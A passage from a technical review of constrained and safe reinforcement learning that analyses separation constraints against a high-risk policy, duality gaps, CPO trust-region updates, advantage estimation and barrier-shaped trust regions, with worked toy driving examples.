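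*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that CMDPs have no duality gap, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy is strictly within every limit. The proof shows that the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit. If the occupancies of the best policies for two limits are mixed equally, some policy achieves the mixture, and its return and cost are the averages of the original two. The best return at the average limit is therefore at least the average of the two best returns.

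The step about costs does not hold for overlap, because a mixture of policies can have a higher overlap than the average overlap of the policies in it. For example, suppose the high-risk policy turns left 70% of the time, and the learner gets a reward of 1 for each step left and 0 for each step right. If the learner goes left a fraction $q$ of the time, its average reward is $q$. Its overlap with the high-risk policy is $q+0.3$ when $q \le 0.7$ and $1.7-q$ when $q > 0.7$.

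| Overlap limit | Best average reward | Dual value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An overlap limit of 0.5 requires $q\le0.2$. The Lagrangian $q-\lambda(O(q)-0.5)$ is always largest at one of the two ends, where it equals $0.2\lambda$ if the learner always turns right and $1-0.2\lambda$ if it always turns left. The two are equal at $\lambda=2.5$, which gives the dual value of 0.5. No multiplier makes $q=0.2$ the best response. When $\lambda$ is below 2.5, the learner always turns left and its overlap is 0.7, so the multiplier rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 2.5, the learner always turns right and its overlap drops to 0.3, so the multiplier falls.

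A learner that spends half its trips in each mode has an average overlap of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.5, as in the dual solution. But its combined trips match those of a driver with $q=0.5$, whose overlap is 0.8.

Switching of this kind also occurs in ordinary CMDPs, where it does less harm. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third. Choosing evenly between the available actions solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees that the agent learns to do so. With an adjustable multiplier, the agent keeps changing policy, so stopping training at any given point doesn't guarantee a good one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour over time still meets the requirements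 and earns close to the best return. They therefore treat the multiplier as part of the state and keep updating it after training. This works because time spent in a region adds up across policies. Overlap doesn't, so the same method would leave the alternating driver at 0.8.

Duality can also fail when a limit has to hold for a whole range of possible transition probabilities. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a two-state example with a positive duality gap in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. They use an algorithm without multipliers and prove that it converges to a nearly optimal policy within the limits, though they note that a multiplier method may still reach the best policy despite a gap. For a separation constraint, dropping the multiplier would stop the swings between left and right, but it wouldn't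 free the learner stuck at $q=0.9$.

### Why distance alone leads to a corner

A designer might drop the limit and simply push the learner as far from $d_H$ as possible. The best policy for that objective can always be deterministic. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that every achievable occupancy is a weighted average of the occupancies $v_i$ of deterministic policies, and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that these are exactly the corners of the polytope. If $f$ is a convex measure of distance from $d_H$, then

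$$f\Big(\sum_i w_i v_i\Big)\;\le\;\sum_i w_i f(v_i)\;\le\;\max_i f(v_i),$$

so at least one corner is as far from $d_H$ as any mixture. Finding that corner is another matter. Ten states with four actions each allow about a million deterministic policies, and a local search can stop at the wrong one. In the 70/30 example, a learner that starts at $q=0.8$ and climbs ends up always turning left, at a total variation of 0.3, although always turning right would reach 0.7.

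Adding the task reward still leaves the maximum at a corner, because reward is linear in the occupancy and a linear function plus a convex one is convex. This is why no multiplier could produce $q=0.2$. With a cost limit, the right multiplier gives two corners the same value, and every point between them then has that value too, including the correct mixture. With a convex distance term, the points between two tied corners have a lower value than the corners.

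*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies methods that learn a set of distinct skills without a task reward. It shows that these skills all lie at corners of the polytope of state distributions, so each is optimal for some reward function. A corner far from $d_H$ is also optimal for some reward function, but that function may be unrelated to the task.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) encountered this tendency towards determinism in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. As in the football experiments, each new policy must differ from all earlier ones by a set amount. The KL divergence between two policies' actions equals their cross-entropy minus the learner's entropy, so maximising it rewards the learner for acting less randomly. That is usually undesirable because a learner needs some randomness to explore,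 so they use the cross-entropy alone.

Another option is to maximise separation and put the constraint on reward. *Trajectory First* (2025), also about finding varied policies, maximises distance while requiring each policy to keep a set fraction of the best possible return. Because return is linear in the occupancy, the permitted occupancies form a convex set, though the distance can still have several local maxima. This approach is unattractive for safety because it guarantees the designer a level of reward but only as much separation as the optimiser can find.

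### Does convexity matter to a neural network?

Milosevic and Scherf would consider these difficulties less serious. Neural networks make the problem non-convex anyway, so users of deep reinforcement learning already accept local optima. Each trust-region step uses only the slope of the objective at the current policy, and that slope serves as an ordinary reward even when the objective is nonlinear. In a five-by-five grid, they maximised a convex measure of diversity between two policies while keeping the pair close to a starting policy, and came near the best solution.

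The argument is sound, but it applies better to a separation term in the objective than to one in the constraints, because their framework requires every constraint function to be convex. The local optima also have different causes. Paternain and colleagues show that a neural network adds only a small duality gap to a CMDP, and that the gap shrinks as the network becomes more flexible. The gap of 0.3 at the fork arises even though a single parameter can represent every policy exactly, so a more flexible network won't close it.

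### Fixed weights turn separation into a cost limit

All these difficulties come from the fact that overlap bends as the learner changes. If each pair instead has a fixed weight $w(s,a)$, the constraint becomes

$$\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\,d_\pi(s,a)\le \ell_w,$$

which is a cost limit with $w$ as the cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any finite number of such limits leaves a convex polytope of safe occupancies. The duality result applies again, and so does CPO without modification.

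Overlap itself has an exact connection to these limits, which is an original derivation, like the fork calculations. The smaller of two numbers is at most either of them. So for any set $A$ of state-action pairs, with $A^c$ for all the others,

$$O\;\le\;d_\pi(A)+d_H(A^c).$$

The two sides are equal when $A$ contains exactly the pairs that the high-risk policy visits more than the learner does. An overlap limit $\ell$ therefore holds if and only if the learner satisfies $d_\pi(A)\le\ell-d_H(A^c)$ for at least one set $A$. Each of these inequalities is a cost limit that assigns a cost of 1 to every pair in $A$. Ordinarily, several cost limits must all hold, and the feasible set stays convex. Here, satisfying any one of a huge number of limits is enough, which is why the feasible set splits into separate pieces. For the evenly split high-risk policy and a limit of 0.5, assigning the cost to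 the left side gives $q=0$, and assigning it to the right side gives $q=1$. Fixing $A$ makes the problem easy by restricting it to one piece, but that piece may be a poor one.

The weights could also be the high-risk occupancy itself, or the score of a frozen classifier trained to recognise the high-risk policy's data. The choice of weights matters a good deal in the wall-and-crossing example, where the high-risk policy is the driver that speeds through.

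| Weight on each pair | Learner that speeds | Learner that gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the high-risk policy visits it more than a careful driver does, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| High-risk occupancy | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Classifier score, high-risk against careful driving | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The true cost (1 in a wreck) | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The occupancy weights barely separate the two learners, because the destination has the heaviest weight, and the high-risk policy spends most of its time there. The classifier separates them better, and a limit of 0.5 on its score would allow the careful learner and exclude the reckless one. But the classifier needed examples of careful driving. If it had compared the high-risk policy with a learner that still sped, it would have scored every pair they visited at 0.5.

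Besides keeping the constraint convex, fixed weights can count unsafe behaviour that true overlap misses. The driver who always went left had an overlap of only 0.5 with the even mix, but a fixed weight of 1 on both cliffs counts that driver's whole unsafe share.

The cross-entropy of Zhou and colleagues is also a fixed weight: each action is penalised more the likelier it was under an earlier policy. Their results show that a linear measure can still be hard to optimise. They tried seven penalty coefficients for a comparison method that trains a whole population of policies with this measure, and only the smallest, 0.001, converged. Duality can't explain the failures. Zhou and colleagues point to noisy estimates and to a bonus that is present at every step and distorts the task. Their own method counts the task reward only on runs that are sufficiently unlikely under every earlier policy,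 and rewards the remaining runs for being different.

Methods that learn from recorded unsafe behaviour also differ in whether their objectives are convex. Hoang and colleagues keep their comparison of good and bad demonstrations convex by weighting the bad ones no more than the good. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) maximises only the distance from bad demonstrations, which makes its training objective neither convex nor concave.

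### What a high-risk policy adds to a known cost

If the tractable version of separation is a cost limit with a learned cost, a designer who already has a cost may not need a high-risk policy. This concern applies to sTRPO, which works in a CMDP. Suppose its unsafe policy is trained to maximise the same cost that the learner has to limit. Then $d_H$ depends only on the cost function, the simulator and the details of training. With unlimited data from that simulator, the learner could solve the CMDP exactly without $d_H$. The high-risk policy can therefore help only when data, computing time or access to the cost is limited.

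The best reason to penalise risky behaviour directly is that crashes are too rare to provide enough data. Suppose speeding through a crossing causes a crash once in a thousand trips. A learner that speeds on 100 trips has a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and it would need about 100,000 trips to estimate the crash rate to within 10%. A penalty on speeding itself applies on every one of those trips. Collisions are also rare in normal traffic, so *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing self-driving cars, trains a policy to create hazardous encounters. It trains the policy for 400,000 steps in eight types of scenario and uses the same encounters to train a network that rates the risk at each moment.

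A learned signal can also give earlier warning than the cost does. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) found that constraints inferred from safe demonstrations recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those where it has already happened. A high-risk policy's runs likewise include the states leading up to a crash as well as the crash itself.

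A separation constraint is also useful when the cost can be measured only in simulation. A simulator can measure the force of every contact or the distance to every pedestrian, while a real car may have no sensor for either. Runs of a high-risk policy can convey some of this information through states and actions that the real car can observe.

The objection is that a separation constraint is the original cost with errors added. The high-risk policy may miss hazards, the overlap estimate may be wrong, and the weights may penalise harmless behaviour, as they did at the destination. A regulator can interpret a limit of two crashes per thousand trips, but not a limit of 0.5 on a classifier score. At the crossing, the careful learner scores 0.42 even though its true cost is zero, so any limit loose enough to admit it is a poor guide to the true cost of other policies.

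Transferring a learned constraint from simulation adds another error. Qadri and colleagues stress that the set of doomed states, from which failure is unavoidable, depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the data, while the set of failures does not. Suppose a simulated car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. Hitting a wall has the same cost for the real car, but if that car brakes half as hard, it needs 50 metres, and a constraint learned in the simulator would wrongly treat it as safe 40 metres from the wall.

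Most of the case for using the high-risk policy also supports using its data to train a cost critic, which could learn that speeding leads to crashes without comparing occupancies. *ScenePilot* does something similar by learning a risk score from dangerous encounters. The abstract of *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason to go beyond a cost critic. It describes advantage estimates as local signals over a limited number of steps, and the exclusion of unsafe regions as the global planning that joins them into safe trajectories. But an accurate cost critic already predicts cost over the whole future, so the benefit of excluding unsafe regions would depend on how inaccurate critics are in practice.

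An experiment could settle much of this by comparing a learner that has a separation constraint with one that has an ordinary cost limit and a critic trained on the same high-risk runs. Both would get equal time in the simulator. The sTRPO abstract reports fewer violations than seven existing methods but doesn't mention this comparison. Without it, the gain could come from the extra unsafe data alone.

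## How a separation constraint changes a trust-region update

The effect of a separation constraint on each update partly determines whether it adds anything beyond what extra unsafe data provides. Only the abstract of *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (sTRPO) appears to be public, and it contains no equations. This section therefore derives a generic update by combining published results on occupancies with the CPO step. sTRPO's actual update may differ. The numerical examples are original to this report.

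### Turning separation into a reward

A trust-region step needs the slope of every constraint. For a cost limit, the slope is an ordinary policy gradient with the cost as reward. Separation is a nonlinear function $F$ of the learner's occupancy, but the chain rule gives it the same form:

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\pi)=\sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta d_\pi(s,a),\qquad w(s,a)=\frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)},$$

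where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. With $w$ held fixed, $\sum w\,d_\pi$ is $(1-\gamma)$ times the return for a reward of $w$, so the right side is the policy gradient for that reward, up to the same factor. *MARL with General Utilities via Decentralized Shadow Reward Actor-Critic* (2021) calls $w$ the *shadow reward* and trains a critic to predict its discounted total. The catch, as *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) points out, is that $w$ depends on the learner's own occupancy unless $F$ is linear. The learner therefore has to estimate that occupancy, and since counting visits is hopeless in a large state space, the paper fits a model of the occupancy by maximum likelihood.

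For the KL divergence from the high-risk policy, $\sum d_\pi\log(d_\pi/d_H)$, the derivative is $\log(d_\pi/d_H)+1$. Occupancies sum to one, so the 1 adds the same amount for every policy and has no effect. Raising the divergence is then a policy gradient with reward

$$w(s,a)=\log\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_H(s,a)}.$$

Overlap gives something even simpler. The smaller of $d_\pi$ and $d_H$ rises one for one with $d_\pi$ while $d_\pi$ is the smaller, and stops rising once $d_\pi$ is the larger. Lowering overlap is therefore a policy gradient with a cost of 1 on every pair that the learner visits less than the high-risk policy does, and 0 elsewhere. (At an exact tie the slope is undefined, and any cost between 0 and 1 will do.)

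The careless driver from the road-and-ditch example swerves into the ditch with probability 0.01 at each step. It swerves and sits in the ditch about half as often as the high-risk policy, so each of those actions has a cost of 1, while staying on the road has a cost of 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted cost is 100 after a swerve and 49.7 if the driver stays on the road for one step and then drives as before. The difference is about 50, and the driver spends about half its time on the road, so overlap changes about 25 times as fast as the chance of swerving. Cutting that chance from 1% to 0.9% should therefore lower overlap by 0.025, close to the actual drop of 0.027.

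Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023) derive the same kind of gradient for every f-divergence in *f-Policy Gradients*. They use it to bring a learner's state distribution closer to a goal, whereas separation reverses its sign. In each iteration they collect trajectories, fit a smooth density to the visited states, store the resulting reward for each state, and make several PPO-style clipped updates. They warn that the gradient only looks like that of an ordinary reward. The reward changes with the policy, so an algorithm that assumes a fixed reward is solving a different problem.

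The warning matters less for separation. Suppose the target turns left half the time and the learner does so 60% of the time. A learner trained to imitate the target gets a reward for turning right, and if that reward stays frozen, it ends up always turning right, further from the target than it began. A learner trained to move away gets the opposite reward and ends up always turning left, which raises its KL divergence from 0.02 to 0.69, as intended. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so any policy that earns more of the frozen reward has at least the predicted divergence. Overlap is concave, so the true overlap is never more than the frozen costs predict. These guarantees apply to the new policy's actual occupancy, which the learner still has to predict from old data.

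### Hazards the learner already overuses

The overlap cost is zero on any hazard that the learner visits more than the high-risk policy does. At the fork with two cliffs, suppose the high-risk policy turns left on 49.5% of trips, right on 49.5% and goes straight on 1%, while the learner turns left on 80%, right on 5% and goes straight on 15%. The table gives each route's reward under each measure, with $\rho=d_\pi/d_H$. Only the differences within a row matter. The formula for $\mathrm{KL}(d_H\,\|\,d_\pi)$ follows from the gradient in *f-IRL* (2020), which matches a learner to an expert and also puts the fixed distribution first.

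| Aim | Reward | Left ($\rho=1.6$) | Right ($\rho=0.1$) | Straight ($\rho=15$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower overlap | $-1$ if $\rho<1$, else 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower Bhattacharyya coefficient | $-1/(2\sqrt\rho)$ | −0.39 | −1.57 | −0.13 |
| Raise KL, learner first | $\log\rho$ | 0.48 | −2.29 | 2.71 |
| Raise KL, high-risk first | $-1/\rho$ | −0.62 | −9.90 | −0.07 |
| Raise chi-squared | $2(\rho-1)$ | 1.23 | −1.80 | 28.0 |

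Overlap discourages only the right turn. It rewards turning left and going straight equally, so it doesn't steer the learner away from the cliff on the left, where the learner drives off on four trips in five. If the learner stops turning right, it may turn left just as readily as go straight. The smooth measures all rank straight above left, so they do steer the learner away from the cliff.

This requires a safe route that the high-risk policy avoids. If the only routes were left and right, all five measures would send the learner further left.

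KL with the learner first has a different problem, the flashing-headlights loophole. If the near-copy flashes at one road step in a thousand and the high-risk policy flashes with probability $10^{-12}$, the reward is $\log 10^9\approx 20.7$ for each flash and about zero for everything else. The update makes the learner flash more often, which raises the reward per flash. Agarwal and colleagues replace zero densities in the goal distribution with a small positive number, and a similar floor under $d_H$ would cap the reward here. Chi-squared is far worse, with a reward of about two billion per flash.

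The Bhattacharyya coefficient looks like the best compromise of the five. Its reward can't rise above zero, so flashing gains at most 0.5 over copying the high-risk policy exactly, and the push away from an overused hazard weakens but doesn't vanish. But its cost becomes large on pairs the learner rarely visits, where the estimate of $\rho$ is least reliable. Overlap has a milder version of this problem at $\rho=1$, where a tiny error in the estimate switches the cost between 0 and 1, so the cost would be mostly noise on a shared street where both policies spend about equal time.

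### The step

The separation constraint now fits into the CPO update like any other cost. Write $w$ for the overlap cost and $A_w$ for its advantage under the current policy $\pi_k$. For an overlap limit $\ell_O$ the condition is

$$O(\pi_k)+\sum_s d_{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_w(s,a)\;\le\;\ell_O.$$

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* puts its extra cost in the same place and also pairs it with a multiplier method. The linearised step keeps CPO's return gradient $g$ and trust region $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta\le\delta$, but changes the cost condition to $e+b^\top\Delta\le0$, where $b$ is the gradient of overlap and $e=O(\pi_k)-\ell_O$ is the amount by which overlap exceeds its limit.

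Suppose the policy has two parameters, with $g=(1,0)$, $b=(0.6,0.8)$ and $H$ the identity. Let $\delta=0.005$, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. Without the constraint, the best step is $(0.1,0)$, which raises return by 0.1 and overlap by 0.06. If overlap is already at its limit, the best allowed step is $(0.08,-0.06)$, which is at right angles to $b$. This step is the same length but raises return by 0.08, which is 20% less.

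| Overlap relative to its limit | Weight on overlap, $\nu$ | Step | Change in return | Change in overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 below | 0 | (0.100, 0.000) | +0.100 | +0.06 |
| 0.03 below | 0.35 | (0.094, −0.033) | +0.094 | +0.03 |
| At the limit | 0.60 | (0.080, −0.060) | +0.080 | 0 |
| 0.05 above | 1.06 | (0.039, −0.092) | +0.039 | −0.05 |
| 0.08 above | 1.67 | (0.000, −0.100) | 0 | −0.08 |
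| More than 0.10 above | none | (−0.060, −0.080) | −0.060 | −0.10 |

The changes are first-order predictions. Once overlap is more than 0.08 over the limit, even the best step that restores the limit loses return. Beyond 0.10, no step inside the trust region restores it. CPO then makes its recovery step, straight down the slope of overlap:

$$\Delta=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

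The weights come from a closed-form solution that Achiam and colleagues derive for a single constraint. With $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$, the step is $\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$, and whenever the constraint affects the step,

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-e^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda e}{s}.$$

(Their appendix writes the trust region without the factor of ½. Anyone who copies that version with the same $\delta$ will get steps about 30% shorter.)

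At the limit, the learner keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2/(qs)}$ of the gain. This is 0.8 in the example, but it falls to 0.14 if the cosine of the angle between $g$ and $b$ is 0.99. The fraction also depends on curvature. If the second parameter has four times the curvature of the first, so that $H$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal, the learner keeps only 55% of the gain even with the same $g$ and $b$, because sideways movement uses more of the trust region.

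CPO computes $\nu$ afresh at every update, which avoids a problem with fixed multipliers. In the earlier fork example, where the high-risk policy turned left 70% of the time, no fixed multiplier could hold the learner at the best permitted policy, which turned left 20% of the time. A CPO learner that starts below 20% increases its rate of left turns to 20% and stays there.

The recovery step is less dependable. With the same limit of 0.5, a learner that turns left 90% of the time has an overlap of 0.8. It already turns left more often than the high-risk policy, so the overlap cost applies only to right turns. Recovery therefore moves it to 100% left, where overlap is 0.7. Overlap can't fall further without first rising, so the learner stays over the limit indefinitely. A cost limit doesn't have this problem, because cost is linear in the occupancy.

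The CMDP's original cost limit still applies, so the update has at least two constraints. CPO can handle several by solving a small convex problem for their weights, but Achiam and colleagues used only one in their experiments, and their recovery step is designed for one. Suppose the gradient of the original cost is $(0.6,-0.8)$ and both constraints are at their limits. Either constraint alone would reduce the gain by 20%. Together they allow no gain, because any sideways movement that lowers overlap raises cost, and vice versa. This could happen if avoiding the crossing led the car onto a footpath.

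Adding a multiple of the overlap cost to the original cost and limiting the total is one way to return to a single constraint. Achiam and colleagues do this with the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state in place of the overlap cost. Neither part can be negative, so a limit on the total also limits the original cost. But harmless behaviour that the learner shares with the high-risk policy then counts towards the limit.

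### How far the occupancy can move in one step

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound that connects the trust region's limit on actions to the change in occupancy. They write the change in the state occupancy as

$$d_{\pi'}-d_\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P_{\pi'})^{-1}(P_{\pi'}-P_\pi)\,d_\pi,$$

where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under $\pi$. Reading from the right, the old policy visits its usual states, the new policy makes different moves from them, and the inverse matrix adds up everything that follows from those moves. One step of difference is at most twice the average total variation between the two policies' actions, and the discounted future multiplies it by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With Pinsker's inequality, this gives

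$$\mathrm{TV}(d_{\pi'},d_\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi'(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}.$$

For state-action occupancies, the leading factor becomes $1/(1-\gamma)$. Overlap is one minus the total variation distance between the learned policy's occupancy and the high-risk policy's, so by the triangle inequality an update can't change the overlap by more than the total variation distance it moves the learned policy's occupancy.

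With a KL radius of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on total variation is about 7, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. At the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, the bound is about 14. Guaranteeing that overlap changes by at most 0.05 per update at a discount factor of 0.99 would require a radius of $5\times10^{-7}$, 20,000 times smaller than the usual 0.01.

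The overtaking driver shows that large changes can happen, which a loose bound alone doesn't prove. At the first step, the driver pulls out with probability 0.01. Once in the oncoming lane, it accelerates with probability 0.01 and otherwise pulls back in. Accelerating there leads to a wreck, while not pulling out or pulling back in is safe from then on. The high-risk policy always pulls out and always accelerates. The driver's overlap with that policy is 0.0002.

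Suppose one update raises the chance of pulling out to 0.346 and the chance of accelerating to 1. This update fits within a KL radius of 0.01 because the radius limits the average divergence over the old policy's states. The decision whether to pull out happens once per trip and carries 1% of the occupancy, so its own divergence can be nearly 1. The decision whether to accelerate carries about 0.01%, so it can change completely while adding almost nothing to the average.

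The overlap predicted from the old policy's data is 0.017 after this update, so the update would pass a limit of 0.02. The true overlap is 0.346, and the driver crashes on more than a third of its trips. The prediction again leaves out the combined effect of the two changes. CPO's line search would not detect the error, because it checks the same prediction on the same data. Running the proposed policy in the simulator before accepting it would reveal the error.

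A different trust region might not help. Trivedi and colleagues report that their overlap-based limits on successive policies reduce extreme probability ratios without shrinking the average update. These limits might block the jump from 0.01 to 1, but the bound on occupancy depends on the average change in actions, which can still add up over a long trip.

### Estimating the advantages

The step also needs advantages for return, cost and separation, and the learner has to estimate all of them from a limited number of trips. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which the sTRPO abstract makes central to its method, is the standard tool. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start from a critic $V(s)$ that predicts the discounted total from each state onwards. The error in its prediction over one step is

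$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If $V$ is exact, $\delta_t$ is on average equal to the advantage of the action taken at time $t$. If it is not, the learner can rely on it less by using $k$ steps of real rewards before switching to the critic. GAE averages these estimates over all $k$, with weights that shrink by a constant factor. The average simplifies to

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\eta)^l\,\delta_{t+l},$$

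where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the parameter that the paper calls $\lambda$. At $\eta=0$ only the one-step error counts. The estimate then has little noise but inherits the critic's mistakes. At $\eta=1$ the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. This introduces no bias however poor the critic is, but it is noisy because it includes the luck of the whole remaining trip. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the more harmful of the two, since more data reduces noise but can leave a biased learner at a poor solution.

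Rare, delayed hazards make $\eta$ hard to choose. Suppose a crash comes 20 steps after the mistake that caused it, and the critic has not yet learned to predict any cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate for that mistake includes 82% of the crash's cost at $\eta=1$, 29% at $\eta=0.95$, and less than one part in a million at $\eta=0.5$.

Achiam and colleagues used $\eta=0.5$ for the cost advantages of their ant and humanoid robots, and 0.95 for the reward advantages. For cost, 0.92 worked nearly as well, but 1 made the estimated cost gradient much too large, and CPO took unsafe steps. An overestimated gradient makes the correction too small. In the worked step, if overlap is 0.05 over the limit and the estimate of $b$ is twice its true length, overlap falls by only 0.025.

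A separation cost, like an accurate cost critic, could signal the danger within a short window, before the collision, as long as the high-risk policy makes the mistake more often than the learner does.

Advantages add up in the same way as rewards, so a learner can merge the three into a *joint advantage*,

$$A_{\text{joint}}=A_r-\nu_c A_c-\nu_O A_w,$$

and pass it to plain TRPO. With the weights that solve the constrained problem, this gives the same direction as a CPO step with two constraints. With fixed weights it becomes a penalty method, with the swings between extremes that fixed multipliers cause.

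### What sTRPO is reported to do

The abstract describes an auxiliary unsafe policy and the exclusion of regions where the learner overlaps with it. It also presents a joint advantage based on GAE as the main novelty. It does not give the formula for the joint advantage or the measure of overlap, or explain how the method sets any weights.

It also calls the optimisation "dual-stage" without defining the stages. If the first stage took a reward step and the second removed the part that raises overlap, the result would differ from the CPO step. In the example at the limit, the reward step $(0.1,0)$ would become $(0.064,-0.048)$, which keeps 64% of the gain instead of the 80% that CPO keeps, because the correction also shortens the step. Rescaling the corrected step to the full length would recover the CPO solution.

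The claimed result of the two stages is "monotonic improvement in both reward and safety objectives". This is usually possible for a small enough step. In the example, every direction between $(0.8,-0.6)$ and $(0,-1)$ raises return and lowers overlap, and a step of length 0.1 halfway between them improves each by about 0.045. When the task and risk gradients conflict, *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) allows only directions strictly between the two edges of this range, so every update makes some progress on both objectives. When overlap is at its limit, CPO's step lies exactly on one edge, where overlap stays the same to first order and a small error can push it over the limit.

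In that paper, the risk signal also weakens as a violation grows, so that risk doesn't dominate the update when a quick correction is unlikely. CPO instead raises $\nu$ as the violation grows and eventually ignores return. No method can keep strictly improving both return and overlap. If the overlap limit binds at the best policy that satisfies it, and no other constraint is active, $g$ and $b$ point in the same direction there, so any small step that raises return also raises overlap.

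Another way to get a guarantee is to treat safety as part of the reward. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adds a safety term to the advantage and leaves TRPO's update unchanged. TRPO's proof of improvement then applies to the combined objective, since the KL limit works the same way whatever the advantage measures. Safety can still get worse if return rises enough to compensate, and how much is enough depends on the weight given to safety. A separation term could also be added to the combined objective. Its reward changes with the policy, but the true divergence is never below the value predicted with that reward held fixed, so the improvement guarantee still holds. The guarantee assumes that the advantages and occupancy ratios are exact.

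CPO's bounds on constraint overshoot and on the return lost in a single trust-region step resemble sTRPO's reported per-iteration bounds on constraint satisfaction and the loss of safety. Both CPO bounds contain the factor $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. If sTRPO's bounds have this form, they are just as weak at ordinary settings. Achiam and colleagues also describe an idealised update that never lowers return or breaks a limit. Its objective includes a penalty for changing the policy, and each constraint includes a similar margin. They did not use it because the penalties are so steep at discount factors near 1 that the steps would probably be tiny.

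The experiments compare sTRPO with seven existing methods on Safety Gymnasium, and the abstract reports significantly fewer constraint violations with competitive task performance. It does not name the methods or give scores, tasks or cost limits. Safety Gymnasium includes navigation tasks, in which a robot with distance sensors must reach goals without touching hazards, and tasks that limit a robot's speed. How methods rank on these tasks depends partly on the cost limit. Kanwar and colleagues, for instance, set it to zero for every method they compared, although many of those methods were designed for a positive limit. Fewer violations at a limit of 25 would be a much weaker result than at a limit of zero.

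## Trust regions that exclude unsafe policies by their cost

Researchers have also used Safety Gymnasium to test methods that keep a learner away from unsafe policies without training one, using the cost limit to decide which policies to exclude. The closest alternative to sTRPO is Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), which Milosevic and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. C-TRPO reshapes the trust region so that it never reaches the cost limit, whereas CPO keeps TRPO's trust region and cuts off the part beyond the limit.

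### A trust region with a barrier

TRPO's trust region gets its shape from a convex function of the occupancy. For any such function $\Phi$, the *Bregman divergence* between two occupancies is

$$D_\Phi(d_1\,\|\,d_2)=\Phi(d_1)-\Phi(d_2)-\nabla\Phi(d_2)^\top(d_1-d_2).$$

This is the gap at $d_1$ between $\Phi$ and its tangent at $d_2$. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the gap is never negative. If $\Phi$ is $\sum d(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the gap equals the average KL divergence that TRPO limits.

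Milosevic and colleagues add a second term to this function:

$$\Phi_C(d)=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\,\phi\big(\ell-J_c\big).$$

Here $\ell-J_c$ is the *margin*, the amount by which the policy's cost is below the limit, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the barrier. $\phi$ is convex and, like $-\log x$, becomes infinitely steep as the margin falls to zero. The tangent at a policy close to the limit is therefore almost vertical, which leaves a very large gap between the tangent and $\phi$ at the current policy. The divergence is infinite at the limit, so a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies.

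The car that can go slow or fast has a cost limit of 2, which allows it to speed at most 25% of the time. If its current policy speeds 20% of the time, at a cost of 1.67, an ordinary trust region with a radius of 0.01 includes a policy that speeds 26.6% of the time, whose cost of 2.10 exceeds the limit. With the barrier $-\log x$ and $\beta=1$, the region ends at 20.6% and a cost of 1.71. Each update can use up at most 13% of the remaining margin, so the policy can approach 25% but never reach it.

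C-TRPO uses a barrier only to measure the distance between successive policies, so the best safe policy stays the same. Other methods add a barrier to the objective, which pulls the final policy away from the true optimum. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of C-TRPO with infinitely small steps never leaves the safe set and converges to the best return within the cost limit. The proof requires a safe starting policy, exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a very flexible policy representation, such as a separate parameter for each state-action pair.

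### The practical step

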